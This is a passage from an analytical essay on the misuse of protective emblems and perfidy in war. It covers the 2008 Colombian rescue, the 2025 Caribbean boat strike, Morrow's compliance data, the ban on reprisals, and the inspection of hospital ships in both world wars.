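On 2 July 2008 Colombian military intelligence freed 15 hostages from the FARC, a left-wing guerrilla army, without killing anyone. The hostages included the politician Ingrid Betancourt and three American contractors. The rescuers posed as an international aid mission that would fly the captives to another rebel camp. *Colombia* (Vieira, 2008) describes white helicopters with the logo of an invented humanitarian organisation and signs meaning "no weapons", and a fake camera crew with the logos of two real television stations. One member of the team wore a bib with the ICRC's red cross emblem.

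The guerrillas had reason to find this plausible. In a handover earlier that year, the ICRC had marked Venezuelan helicopters with the red cross and put two of its delegates aboard each one, with the agreement of both governments and the FARC (ICRC, 2008).

At first the government did not mention the bib. Two weeks after the rescue, CNN reported that it had seen photographs of the bib, and President Álvaro Uribe admitted the misuse and apologised. He said, according to the CNN story reprinted in the ICRC's *Colombia, Misuse of the Emblem*, that an officer had panicked when he saw so many guerrillas as the helicopter came in to land, and had put the bib on over his jacket. On 4 August a television station broadcast a leaked video that showed a man wearing the bib before the helicopters took off. Towards the end the team burned their emblems, and someone joked about "burning the evidence".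 Uribe conceded that the whole truth had not come out, and his defence minister apologised again.

After the first apology, an ICRC spokesman called the admission "very important", according to Swissinfo. The organisation took a harder tone after the video, saying that it deplored what appeared to be deliberate misuse.

Vice President Francisco Santos said there had been no war crime because the operation had not killed or injured anyone. That is a fair answer to the most serious charge, but the law forbids soldiers from wearing the red cross even if nobody gets hurt. The team also captured two guerrillas. One of them, the unit's commander, said through his lawyer that the red cross and the apparent reporters had helped convince him. If that is true, the operation was arguably perfidy, which covers capture as well as killing.

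Human Rights Watch (2008) warned that the misuse could put aid workers' lives at risk. Expatica reported the more specific fear that the FARC would no longer hand captives to the Red Cross. The evidence from the following months is against this. On 23 July, a week after Uribe's admission, the FARC released eight civilians to the ICRC, which it had asked to collect them, according to the ICRC news release *Colombia* (2008). In August an ICRC spokesman told Vieira that none of its 12 offices in the country had had trouble since the rescue. The following February the FARC released four soldiers and police officers through the ICRC, although the sound of an aircraft overhead caused considerable tension at the handover (ICRC, *Colombia*, 2009).

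Nobody has shown that an aid worker was harmed because of the bib, and the most specific prediction was wrong. This doesn't rule out harm in a remote district, or to small aid groups with no spokesman in Bogotá.

### The strike on a boat in the Caribbean

On 2 September 2025 an American military aircraft attacked a boat that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs. The attack killed 11 people and began a long campaign of such strikes. In January 2026 the New York Times reported that the aircraft looked like a civilian plane. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed this to AP, which added that the plane belonged to a secret surveillance fleet and carried its weapons inside the fuselage.

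If this was a war, as the administration maintains, then killing an enemy while posing as a civilian is perfidy. The Pentagon's own manual gives "feigning civilian status and then attacking" as an example, and the US Navy's manual says this "puts all civilians at hazard". Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) adds that, according to officials, the plane flew low enough for the people on the boat to see it. The organisation does not accept that there was a war and regards the strikes as extrajudicial executions whatever the aircraft looked like, but it argues that the attack would break the rules even on the administration's own terms.

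The Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said the military uses "a wide array of standard and nonstandard aircraft" and reviews each one for compliance with the law of armed conflict. Wilson defended the plane's legality but did not say how it was painted.

Charles Dunlap, a Duke University law professor and retired Air Force lawyer, defends the military in *Perfidious planes?* (2026). He argues that a paint scheme cannot prove intent to betray, which perfidy requires. Many lawful military aircraft are versions of commercial ones, and drug traffickers also fly civilian models, so traffickers might mistake such a plane for one of their own. He also cites reports that the plane's transponder was broadcasting a military identity, which would be an odd choice for a crew trying to pass as civilians. In addition, he relies on a September 2025 New York Times report citing a source who said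 that the people on the boat turned back after spotting a military aircraft following them.

If the people on the boat knew that the plane was military, it did not deceive them, and the accusation of perfidy fails. But the source may have been describing what the aircraft was, not what the crew thought it was. Smugglers might turn back from any plane that circled them. Several experts doubted that the boat had equipment to receive the transponder's signal, so the transponder is better evidence of the Americans' intentions than of the crew's beliefs.

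Dunlap's least convincing argument is that the military had no motive for a disguise because a boat cannot outrun a plane. But a crew that recognises an attacker can also stop and surrender. A better innocent explanation is that someone painted the plane for surveillance, where a civilian look may be lawful, and someone else later chose it for an attack. That would make intent hard to prove, but it would not help a crew who thought the plane was civilian.

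Nobody outside the government knows exactly how the plane was painted, or why commanders chose it. Dunlap cites a commentator who thought there was too little information even to identify the type of aircraft. The Defense Department has refused to release the full video. Nobody from the boat can say what they saw, because a second strike killed the two people who had survived the first.

### Who paid for the disguise

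| | Pakistan | Colombia | Caribbean |
|---|---|---|---|
| People deceived | Families in Abbottabad and the junior health workers | The guerrillas guarding the hostages | Possibly the people on the boat |
| How others found out | A newspaper within four months of the campaign's start, then the Taliban | CNN after two weeks, then a leaked video | A newspaper after four months |
| Known change in behaviour | Parents in other districts refused vaccines | None: the FARC kept dealing with the ICRC | None |

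The scale of the deception does not explain these outcomes. The Colombians invented an entire aid mission, while Afridi's team gave real vaccine to children in one city, but harm to people outside the operation has been measured only in the Pakistani case.

One difference is that the FARC could ask the ICRC directly whether a mission was genuine, because it arranged each release with the organisation in confidential talks. It also needed the ICRC to hand over captives safely. A Pakistani mother had no one to ask whom she trusted more than her cleric, and refusing the vaccine seemed harmless, since most unvaccinated children never develop polio. In terms of the earlier model, she saw little harm in turning away an honest vaccinator and terrible harm in admitting a false one, so a very low share of false vaccinators was enough to make her refuse.

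Pakistan also had an organised group that wanted people to distrust vaccinators and had preachers and radio programmes to spread that message. The FARC had no interest in discrediting the ICRC. Without a hostile campaign, the reaction may stay local, as it did after the raid on Ibn Sina hospital in Jenin, where the known fear is among the hospital's own patients and staff.

Researchers could also measure a loss of trust in Pakistan because a national survey happened to record children's birth dates and vaccinations from before and after the disclosure. No comparable survey records whether Colombian villagers hesitated before letting in an aid worker, or whether boat crews in the Caribbean now flee from civilian planes, including any on search-and-rescue flights.

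## Whether one side's violations lower the other side's compliance

Marines who had heard about the Goettge patrol said that Japanese treachery had taught them to take no prisoners. Stories like this suggest that one side's violations provoke the other's, but they come from wars in which both sides broke the rules. A fair test must also include wars in which one side broke a rule and the other kept following it.

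### A century of wars, scored

The political scientists James Morrow and Hyeran Jo collected data that allow such a test. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes the data, which cover twentieth-century wars between states, from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. They divided each war into pairs of opponents and scored each side's conduct towards the other on nine issues: prisoners, the wounded, civilians, cultural property, aerial bombing, conduct at sea, chemical and biological weapons, ceasefires, and declarations of war. For example, France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is a separate case from Germany's treatment of French prisoners.

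Morrow rated states' compliance on four levels, based on how serious and frequent their violations were. A state in "full compliance" committed no known violations, and one in "high compliance" committed only minor or infrequent ones. A state in "low compliance" committed frequent major violations, and one in "noncompliance" ignored the rule. Of 947 scores based on evidence, 41% were full compliance, 32% high, 21% low and 6% noncompliance, according to draft book chapters that Morrow presented at a New York University law seminar (IILJ, *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009*, 2009).

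Enemies tended to behave alike. In a slightly different set of 1,066 scores, the two sides were at the same level 54% of the time and more than one level apart only 7% of the time. Given how common each level was, about a third would have matched by chance. Some of the remaining similarity is not due to retaliation, because few states use chemical weapons in any war and most armies mistreat some civilians. Morrow therefore estimated how closely enemies' conduct matched after allowing for the issue, the two sides' relative power, their forms of government and the intensity of the war.

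### What predicted compliance

*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) reports the main results, and the 2009 chapters give the effect sizes. The issue at stake had the largest effect on compliance. States complied best on chemical and biological weapons, followed by ceasefires, conduct at sea, aerial bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners and, last, civilians. The best and worst issues differed by about one level of compliance, such as the difference between high and low.

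This ranking roughly follows the number of people who are in a position to break each rule. Soldiers cannot use poison gas unless their commanders supply it, and a ship's captain decides whether to rescue enemy sailors, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. The wounded and prisoners, the issues closest to the red cross and the white flag of surrender, are sixth and seventh of the eight. (Morrow analysed declarations of war separately.)

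When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, the opponent's conduct mattered about as much as the issue. If the opponent's conduct was three levels worse, at noncompliance instead of full compliance, a state's own conduct was about one level worse. This response was substantial, though far from one-for-one, and it was between 28% and 162% stronger than when only one side or neither had ratified.

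Morrow and Jo's explanation is that treaties make clear which acts are violations. The later chapters give this only weak support. When both states had ratified, responses to clear violations were no stronger than responses to disputed ones, though there were only ten disputed cases. Perhaps ratification matters more because each side knows the other has publicly accepted the rule.

Democracies that had ratified a treaty committed fewer violations than democracies that had not, and the difference was about three-quarters as large as the gap in violations between the rules on chemical weapons and those on civilians. For other governments, ratifying made no difference unless the enemy had also ratified. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of all, partly because democracies carried out most of the large bombing campaigns and there was no treaty on aerial bombing in force for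 any state to ratify. Leaving out bombing reduced their extra violations by about a third.

### Retaliation or coincidence

If each side's violations increase the other's, a simple comparison exaggerates how strongly either one responds. Morrow (2009), in *Modeling Minutia*, tried to correct for this by replacing the opponent's actual violation score with one predicted from other facts. On a scale from 1 to 16, a one-point worsening in the opponent's score was associated with a worsening of 0.2 to 0.35 points in the state's own score, or 0.37 to 0.66 points if both had ratified the relevant treaty. The method works only if the facts used for the prediction affect a state's conduct solely through its opponent's conduct, which is hard to guarantee in a war.

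The timing also suggests retaliation. After one side's first violation on an issue, the other had an estimated 40% chance or more of committing its own first violation the next day, and about a five in six chance within five days. By comparison, a side had about a 15% chance of committing a first violation in the whole first month of a war. But both sides may start killing prisoners in the same week because that is when they first fight at close range. Morrow himself notes that the dates do not show why either side committed its violations.

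Violations seem to provoke other violations mostly on the same issue. If states often avenged attacks on their wounded by killing prisoners, unusually bad treatment of the wounded by one side should go with unusually bad treatment of prisoners by the other. Morrow tested 28 such pairings of different issues and found a statistically detectable link in only five, two of which ran in the opposite direction. About three would appear by chance at the loose standard he used. He calls this evidence of "firewalls" between the rules but admits that it is weak. If the firewalls are real, a false white flag may endanger soldiers who want to surrender but not ambulances.

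Morrow also looked for states that behaved well while their enemies ignored a rule. Most of those he found had no real means of retaliating. In seven cases, a state seems to have deliberately chosen restraint despite frequent major violations by the other side, and all seven involved treating enemy wounded humanely. Morrow concludes that such restraint is rare. But only 61 of the 947 scores, across all issues, reached the level of noncompliance, so seven cases on the wounded alone is a notable number.

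### When soldiers act without orders

Morrow and Jo found that states were more likely to respond in kind to violations by individual soldiers than to violations that were state policy. This is surprising, because violations that are policy do more damage. When soldiers acted on their own, their state's compliance was still high about two-thirds of the time. When the violations were policy, compliance was low or absent in nearly three-fifths of cases. Morrow suggests that retaliation is unlikely to sway a government that has already decided to break the rule, but may push one that opposes the violations to discipline its soldiers.

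His later work makes the finding less certain. In the main 2009 analysis, responses to individual violations were only slightly stronger than responses to official ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A second analysis measured how closely the two sides' scores matched and found a clear difference only where both had ratified the relevant treaty. These results suggest that enemies respond to unauthorised violations about as strongly as to official ones, and perhaps more strongly.

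Flags and emblems are vulnerable because one person can abuse them without orders. A soldier can fake a surrender with a white sheet, and a driver can load rifles into an ambulance. Even a government that wants to keep the rule cannot promise that all its soldiers will, and its enemy cannot easily tell whether a violation was one soldier's decision or secret policy.

A government can punish a soldier who violates the rules without orders. If states retaliate partly to make the other side control its soldiers, prompt public punishment might persuade them not to retaliate. The Taliban's apology for the 2011 ambulance bombing may have had this aim, but the Kabul bombing seven years later left the apology with little credibility.

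Morrow's scores do not measure the misuse of emblems, and a few false red crosses would barely affect a country's score for its treatment of the wounded over a whole war. Morrow writes that perfidy makes the other side less willing to spare protected people, but he supports this with stories from the Second World War, not with his data. The scores also cannot show whether conduct recovered after a bad month. When he and Jo had no information about one side, they assumed it had behaved like a well-disciplined army, although the main patterns remained when he left those cases out.

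The data also leave out civil wars and insurgencies, which make up most current wars. Rebels cannot ratify the Geneva Conventions, so these wars lack the condition most strongly linked to reciprocity in Morrow's results. Researchers studying Afghanistan estimated in 2010 that when international forces killed two civilians in an incident, insurgents carried out about one additional attack in the same district over the next six weeks as a result. This is good evidence that killing civilians provokes violence, but weaker evidence that violations lower the other side's compliance, because the killings were not necessarily unlawful and the insurgents may have attacked soldiers, which is not a violation.

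### How fear can spread violations

Violations can spread even among soldiers who would prefer to keep the rules. In Morrow's model of the battlefield, soldiers from two armies meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to honour a rule or violate it before he knows what the other will do. If both honour it, neither gains or loses. If both violate it, each loses 1. If only one violates it, he gains T, the temptation, minus *t*, the strength of his scruples, which varies from 0 to 1 among soldiers. The other man receives V, his vulnerability, which is negative.

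If V is below −1, a soldier who expects a violation does better to commit one himself. Take the invented values T = 0.1 and V = −1.4, and a soldier who expects 20% of the enemy to violate the rule. Honouring it costs him 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28 on average. Violating it costs him 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (*t* − 0.1), which is less than 0.28 only if *t* is below 0.2. If scruples are evenly spread, 20% of soldiers have a *t* that low, so 20% violate the rule, just as everyone expected. Other expectations give other results:

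| Share of the enemy expected to violate | Share of soldiers who then violate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% |

The expected and actual shares of soldiers who violate the rule match at 20%, 50% and 100%, and Morrow shows that any of these can last if both sides expect it. Suppose that soldiers revise their expectations as they see what happens. If a rumour raises the expected share from 20% to 30%, only 27% violate the rule, so expectations gradually fall back to 20%. If the rumour raises it to 60%, 70% violate the rule, so expectations keep rising until everybody violates it. If V is −1.5 instead, everybody ends up violating the rule whatever they expected at first.

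The infantryman watching the farmhouse also based his choice on how often he expected a trick, but in that model his choice did not affect how many tricks there were. Here, each army's fear gives the other more reason to fear it. No soldier takes revenge, because none expects to meet the same opponent twice. Self-protection may therefore partly explain why enemies behave similarly in Morrow's data. If so, an army could limit the damage from a false surrender by telling its soldiers accurately how rare such tricks are.

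The model suits surrenders better than hospitals, which soldiers can usually spare without immediate danger to themselves.

### What the public will excuse

Governments also have to consider how their own citizens and foreign supporters will react. Chilton (2015) tested in a survey experiment whether public opinion pressures governments to obey the laws of war. The results gave "qualified support" to the idea that democracies may comply when they expect the enemy to do the same. The results are some evidence that reciprocity matters to voters, but expecting an enemy to comply is different from hearing that he has just shot someone under a white flag.

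According to Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers*, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that half of their American respondents would let soldiers go unpunished for massacring women and children if the soldiers were fighting for a just cause. The experiment varied whether the war was just, not how the enemy behaved, but news of the enemy's treachery could easily make people surer that their own side is in the right.

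The surveys may affect the answers. *Breaking Bad* found that asking Americans for their preferences about war crimes left them with a poorer understanding of what the law requires, and that telling them about earlier survey results could increase their support for such crimes. A government or newspaper that reports wide public support for retaliation might have the same effect.

People judging a foreign war seem stricter. In 2019 political scientists described an invented civil war to 2,009 people in the United States, 2,198 in Britain and 2,051 in France. They randomly told each participant that the government's forces were either "following" or "violating" international laws on fighting, and separately did the same for the rebels. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval ranged from 0.33 to 0.43 for forces that broke the law and from 0.52 to 0.58 for forces that obeyed it, depending on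 the country and the side.

The researchers found no sign that participants' view of one side depended on how the other had behaved. Rebels who broke the law lost about as much approval when the government had also broken it as when it had not. Pointing to the other side's earlier violations therefore seems a poor way to win over foreigners, at least when the war is hypothetical and they favour neither side.

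Approval did not always bring much support for intervention. Learning that the rebels obeyed the law raised support for sending troops to their aid from about 8.5% to 16% in the United States, but only from 5% to 7% in Britain, and it made no clear difference in France. A smaller American survey of 549 people in 2024 found that the law mattered more to people when the United States had important interests at stake. Foreign opinion may still restrain an army that needs foreign weapons or fears intervention. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* argues that states at war can be induced to spare civilians if they think other states are likely enough to coerce them.

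All these participants were members of the public answering questions in safety. The ICRC's *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004), which studied combatants, found that they often justify unlawful acts by describing revenge as reciprocity.

### Duties that do not depend on the enemy

Under humanitarian law, an enemy's violations do not justify one's own. States that join the Geneva Conventions promise to respect them "in all circumstances". The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend many treaties after a serious breach by the other side, but not the provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people. In the Kupreškić case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia compared this principle to Kant's view that a person must do his duty whether or not others do theirs.

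Colombia's Constitutional Court has given a simpler reason, that the guarantees belong to people who are not fighting. An army that abuses the red cross therefore cannot forfeit a patient's protection. This seems right even if one thinks of the law of war as a bargain between armies, since the patient had no part in breaking it.

Morrow's results do not contradict this, because they describe what states do, not what they are entitled to do. The harder dispute is whether thinking in terms of reciprocity helps at all. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that it does, because rules gain force from mutual expectations as well as from moral appeal. Soldiers who treat prisoners well "because that's what makes us different" also want others to see them as lawful and worthy of the same treatment. US Army guidance for instructors makes the more practical claim that obeying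 the rules will encourage the enemy to obey them too.

In a 2024 report, by contrast, the ICRC rejected as a fallacy the idea that one side's duties depend on the other's compliance. It warned that the law could not survive the resulting spiral of violations. When ICRC delegates ask commanders about a violation, the commanders often reply by citing the enemy's violations. Critics conclude that appeals to reciprocity are mostly excuses.

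Most commanders who tell delegates that they are responding to enemy violations are probably making excuses. But delegates hear a biased sample, because they ask for explanations when something has gone wrong. They have no reason to ask a commander who treats prisoners well because he wants his own captured soldiers back alive. One way to tell an excuse from a real response is to see whether a commander's violations stop when the enemy's compliance improves, as they should if he was only responding to enemy violations.

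Armed groups can also have reasons for restraint that do not depend on the enemy's conduct. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel movement in the Philippines, rejected revenge attacks on civilians as senseless because they would damage its political cause.

### The ban on reprisals

A reprisal is an act that would normally violate the law of war but that a state commits to force its enemy to stop violating that law. Where the law still allows reprisals, they must be a last resort, proportionate to the original violation and approved at the highest level of government, and they must end as soon as the enemy complies. Article 46 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 bans reprisals against the wounded and sick, medical staff, and the medical buildings and equipment that the convention protects. Article 20 of Additional Protocol I extends the ban to civilian medical units.

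Suppose an army fires a mortar from a hospital courtyard and ignores a warning. If the other legal conditions are met, its enemy may attack the mortar but may not shell a second hospital in retaliation.

Without the ban on reprisals against hospitals, even a mistake could start a cycle of them. If an army's shell hits a hospital by accident and the enemy carries out a reprisal, the army will probably regard that reprisal as the first deliberate attack on a hospital and may respond with another. Jean Pictet, who edited the ICRC's commentaries on the Geneva Conventions, warned that reprisals rarely restore lawful conduct and can create fresh hatred.

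The main objection to the ban is that it gives up a deterrent. The United States argued this about reprisals in general during the negotiations over the Protocol in the 1970s. In Morrow's data, opponents whose conduct matched more closely also had better records overall, which seems to support the objection. At least part of this link comes from how he measured reciprocity. He used the gap between the two sides' scores, so two states that both behaved perfectly count as perfectly reciprocal.

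Fear of retaliation should work best where governments control the means of violating a rule. On the four issues with the least scope for individual violations, which include chemical weapons, both sides complied fully in 57% of cases when both had ratified the treaty and in 37% when neither had. A leader who fears retaliation can keep gas shells in storage but cannot be sure that no frightened soldier will fire on an ambulance. Threatening the other side's hospitals would therefore deter attacks on medical workers less effectively than similar threats deter violations that leaders control, and soldiers acting without orders could set off the retaliation.

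Obeying the ban is still hard for a state whose own hospitals are being bombed. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, asked whether the Protocol's similar ban on reprisals against civilians meant that the victim was supposed to turn the other cheek. The state may attack the air bases the bombers use and try any captured pilots who committed war crimes, but it may not bomb the enemy's patients, who have no more control over those pilots than its own patients do.

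## Inspection, supervision and punishment

A state that suspects its enemy of misusing medical transport can ask to inspect it instead of retaliating. Hospital ships offer the best evidence of whether inspection restores trust, because a warship's crew can stop and search an entire ship. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which governed hospital ships in the First World War, each side told the other the names of its hospital ships, marked them with the red cross and promised not to use them for any military purpose. The enemy had to spare the ships but could search them.

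### Germany's accusation

At the end of January 1917 Germany announced that its submarines would sink merchant ships around Britain without warning. It also said it had conclusive proof that enemy hospital ships were carrying troops and munitions. According to the Evening Post's *Germany Paves the Way* (1917), Germany would no longer tolerate hospital ships between a line from Flamborough Head in Yorkshire to the Dutch island of Terschelling and another from Ushant in Brittany to Land's End. The lines enclosed the English Channel and the southern North Sea, which wounded British soldiers had to cross on their way home from France.

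The British government denied the charge and said it had never received the proofs that Germany claimed to have sent. It added that Germany was free to search the ships. The Spectator (1917) pointed out that Germany had never done so, although it was always boasting that its navy sailed the North Sea unhindered.

Germany's failure to use its right of search is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because to search a hospital ship in the Channel, a submarine would have had to surface among British patrols and wait while a few of its sailors rowed across. But Germany could have asked for neutral inspectors, and banning every hospital ship from the area was an odd remedy for misuse by some of them. The timing also suggests that Germany mainly wanted the area clear for its submarines.

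Since no German had searched a ship, both governments had to argue from what was visible from outside. An Admiralty statement, *British Hospital Ships*, insisted that the ships carried only patients, medical staff and medical stores, and that they floated higher than heavily loaded ships. Their height in the water would count against a cargo of shells, but 500 soldiers weigh too little to make a large ship sit much lower.

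### The sinkings of 1917

The Taranaki Daily News' *Attacks on Hospital Ships* (1918) is an openly partisan list of dates and losses. On 20 March 1917 a submarine torpedoed the Asturias, killing 43 people, and ten days later another torpedo hit the Gloucester Castle in the Channel. In mid-April British and French aircraft bombed the German town of Freiburg in reprisal, as the Otago Daily Times' *Attacks on Hospital Ships* (1917) reported. Three days later, submarines sank the Donegal and the Lanfranc. The Lanfranc was carrying wounded German prisoners, 15 of whom drowned.

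The bombing did not stop the sinkings, though the submarines may have left port before their crews could hear of it. The Admiralty then announced that it could no longer mark its hospital ships in the usual way, because the markings made them easier targets. One of the two ships lost on 17 April was already carrying wounded men without markings, so distrust of the red cross cannot explain that attack.

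The wounded of both sides also suffered. The Spectator (1917) reported that in February Germany stopped the exchange of badly wounded prisoners by British hospital ship on the grounds that the crossing was "no longer" safe, a danger Germany had created. It was willing to consider Dutch steamers instead.

In May a submarine sank the Dover Castle in the Mediterranean, far from the barred zone. A German court tried the submarine's commander, Karl Neumann, in 1921 and acquitted him. It found that he had followed his superiors' orders and had believed they were lawful reprisals for British misuse. The German Admiralty's accusation had helped to persuade Neumann, whether or not the Admiralty itself believed it.

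### Spanish officers on board

Spain, which was neutral, negotiated an agreement to protect hospital ships. According to *The Pirate War*, a newspaper report of August 1917, Germany agreed to give them safe conduct if Spanish naval officers on board guaranteed that the ships carried only sick and wounded people. Britain and France accepted, and eleven Spanish officers set out for the ports the Allies had named. Lord Robert Cecil, a British minister, told the Commons that he hoped the attacks were over, but that Germany had not yet given a definite assurance, according to the Auckland Star's *Hospital Ships* (1917). In September Spain's foreign minister announced that the agreement covered the Mediterranean and the Atlantic as far north as the English Channel, the North Otago Times' *On the Seas* (1917) reported.

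A Spanish officer could inspect the holds in port and then stay with the ship, which no submarine crew could do. Germany had more reason to believe him than to believe the British Admiralty. His presence also made an attack riskier for Germany, because a torpedo might kill an officer of a country it wanted to keep neutral. A submarine captain who still suspected that the ship carried shells therefore had a reason to let it pass. The evidence cannot show whether the added credibility or the added risk mattered more.

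That November an American ship on a relief mission put the arrangement at risk. In a telegram to Washington, Sims reported that the steamer Kiowa had reached Gibraltar on its way to Marseille with food and medical stores for Serbian prisoners of war (Sims, 1917, *Vice Admiral William S. Sims, Commander, United States Naval Forces*). It was painted white, with a red cross on the side and a red cross flag, and it lit the inscription on its side at night. But as a supply ship, it was not entitled to a hospital ship's markings under the Hague Convention.

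The British proposed to paint the Kiowa grey, remove the markings and extra lights, and send it on in a convoy. The American admiral at Gibraltar agreed. In a memorandum that Sims quoted, the Admiralty explained that a breach by any one of the Allies could "render all hospital ships in the Mediterranean liable to attack". It asked the Americans to prevent more ships from arriving with markings they had no right to carry. It added that the white paint would not have protected the Kiowa anyway, since the agreement covered only ships that the Allies had notified the enemy about and that carried a Spanish delegate.

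The repainting is a clear case of *revocation*, the withdrawal of the right to show a signal in a way that observers can check. A submarine captain who met the Kiowa after Gibraltar would have seen an ordinary grey steamer in a convoy. The telegram shows only what the British feared, and Germany might have overlooked one mistake. But the British had good reason to be strict, because a genuine hospital ship could lose its protection through an ally's error.

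In January 1918 a German newspaper, the Cologne Gazette, claimed that Spanish officers had admitted that British hospital ships in the Mediterranean were carrying healthy troops. The Spanish government replied that no British hospital ship with a Spanish officer on board had ever carried troops or war material, according to the Dominion's *German Attacks on Hospital Ships* (1918). Spain had a motive to deny any abuse, because admitting it would have meant admitting that its own officers had failed. But its officers had been on the ships, so it could answer the charge from direct knowledge, which nobody outside the Allied side could have done a year earlier.

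### Attacks inside and outside the covered waters

The table sorts the Taranaki Daily News's list of attacks by place and date. It adds the Glenart Castle, which a submarine sank in the Bristol Channel in February 1918, killing more than 150 people.

| | Waters covered by the agreement | Other waters |
|---|---|---|
| February 1915 to July 1917 | Dover Castle; also Britannic and Braemar Castle, which may have hit mines | Asturias (attacked twice), Portugal, Gloucester Castle, Donegal, Lanfranc |
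| August 1917 to early July 1918 | None | Rewa, Glenart Castle, Llandovery Castle |

This suggests only weakly that the scheme worked, because the numbers are tiny. The list has only one attack in the covered waters in the six months before the agreement. If attacks there had continued at random at the same rate, the chance of none in the next eleven months would still have been about one in six. The continued attacks elsewhere make the scheme's success more plausible, because they show that German submarines had not stopped sinking hospital ships altogether.

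The later attacks also went beyond the limits that Germany had announced. The Rewa was outside the barred zone in January 1918 when a torpedo struck directly beneath its illuminated red cross. Nearly all of the roughly 550 people on board survived. On 19 June a British minister told the Commons that Germany had given no notice that it intended to sink hospital ships that kept west of the line from Land's End to Ushant (Hansard (1918)). Eight days later a submarine sank the Llandovery Castle more than 100 miles from land and far outside the zone, and 234 of the 258 people on board died.

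The submarine's commander, Helmut Patzig, wrongly suspected the ship of carrying American airmen and questioned survivors about them. A Spanish officer on board might have helped to convince him that there were none, but Patzig then fired on the lifeboats, which suggests that he cared more about removing witnesses than about learning the truth. In 1921 a German court sentenced two of his officers to four years in prison for their part in the shooting, but both escaped within months.

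Some members of Parliament wanted hospital ships to carry captured German officers of the highest available rank. The officers' presence would give submarine captains another reason not to attack, though it would not prove what the ships were carrying. In late July the government was still considering how to protect the ships (Hansard (1918)). The Geneva Conventions now forbid using prisoners as shields in this way.

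### The Ophelia

The British searched the German hospital ship Ophelia early in the First World War. According to Historical RFA, a website on naval support ships, it sailed from Wilhelmshaven in October 1914, supposedly to look for survivors of a German torpedo boat that a British submarine had sunk. A British submarine crew saw it on 8 October. Ten days later the destroyer HMS Meteor stopped it and took it to Yarmouth. The Crown asked a prize court, which rules on captured ships, to confiscate it as a scout.

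*The German Hospital Ship Ophelia*, a press report of the hearing, sets out the evidence. The submarine's commander said that the Ophelia raised a red cross flag on sighting him, then lowered it, sped up and turned away. The officer who boarded the ship from the Meteor found nothing suspicious, but the surgeon in charge could not say what the ship had been sent to look for. The ship used a secret code, its log recorded no wireless messages except press reports, and it carried far more coloured signal lights than usual.

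The surgeon's lawyer called all this mere suspicion. He said a hospital ship needs wireless so that others can summon it to a wreck, and a code because an uncoded message about a wreck could reveal the position of warships to the enemy. The crew had thrown the ship's code books overboard, as ordered, to keep them from the British. In May 1915 the court declared the Ophelia a lawful prize (*Bogus Hospital Ship*).

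The judge was British and the evidence was circumstantial, so a German officer could reasonably have remained unconvinced. A search can readily find rifles, but a ship used to report enemy movements may carry nothing incriminating. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 dealt with this problem by forbidding hospital ships to possess or use a secret code. Legitimate hospital ships lose some privacy, but inspectors no longer have to guess what a code was for.

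### The Tachibana Maru

In the summer of 1945, the United States avoided interfering with Japanese hospital ships unless it had clear initial evidence of a flagrant violation, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Special War Problems Division* (1945). The department thought Japan was unlikely to interfere with Allied hospital ships except in retaliation. American restraint protected genuine patients on both sides, but it also meant that a Japanese officer who loaded a hospital ship with troops ran little risk of detection. The earlier arithmetic suggests that such a low risk makes cheating attractive.

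On 3 August 1945 two American destroyers intercepted the Tachibana Maru in the Banda Sea, in what is now Indonesia. The navy probably already suspected the ship. The USS Charrette's *Action Report* (1945) describes a mission to find this particular ship, with interpreters, and Marines to help take it over if necessary. The ship's medical inspector, however, later called the boarding a routine check.

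The inspectors opened several large boxes marked with red crosses and found vitamins. Less than an hour after boarding, the search party found mortar shells in other boxes with the same markings. The Americans took the ship to port, where they unloaded about 30 tons of ammunition, some 400 rifles and carbines, 15 light machine guns and 45 small mortars. They found some of the machine guns only on the fourth day of searching, after clearing almost everything else out of the compartment.

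The Japanese hospital ship Tachibana Maru had more than 1,500 supposed patients on board, although it normally carried no more than 700. The USS Charrette's *Report on Japanese Hospital Ship TACHIBANA MARU* (1945) lists their diagnoses, including 550 cases of beriberi, 400 of malaria and one amputated finger. In port they marched off the ship and formed ranks. The American medical officer concluded that they were troops and that the ship resembled a hospital ship only in its markings. Some of the men may once have been ill, since a Japanese doctor said they had come from a hospital and that only the fittest had made the trip.

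The search was dangerous. Eighty armed Americans had to control about 1,500 soldiers who were sleeping on top of rifles and grenades, and the destroyer's captain thought surprise and seasickness had helped to prevent a revolt. A submarine crew could hardly have managed such a search. Inspecting a ship in port before it sails is much safer, but the state that owns the ship has to allow it.

In April 1948 an American military commission in Yokohama sentenced three Japanese lieutenant generals to seven, six and three years, and a major to eighteen months, for using a hospital ship to move troops and supplies in the Dutch East Indies. The CIA's *WACHI Takaji* (1948) records a Reuters report of the sentences. It does not name the ship, which was almost certainly the Tachibana Maru. In Densho's *George Koshi Interview* (1997), a defence lawyer recalled instead that the ship's captain received about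 seven years and some defendants went free. He also recalled meeting the captain after the war, back in command of the same ship. The 1948 report is better evidence on the sentences. If it is right, the commission punished senior officers, who can weigh the risk of prison before they order such a voyage.

Better inspection would not have saved every hospital ship. In 1943 the British government published a long list of German and Italian attacks on properly marked hospital ships (Hansard). In November 1944 British aircraft sank the German hospital ship Tübingen in the Adriatic. According to Britain's explanation, which the ICRC reproduces, the leading pilot could not identify the ship and asked another pilot to signal base for instructions. The second pilot had recognised it as a hospital ship from its markings, but he did not tell his leader because he assumed that his leader had recognised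 it too and must have some special reason to consider an attack.

### Who supervises the red cross today

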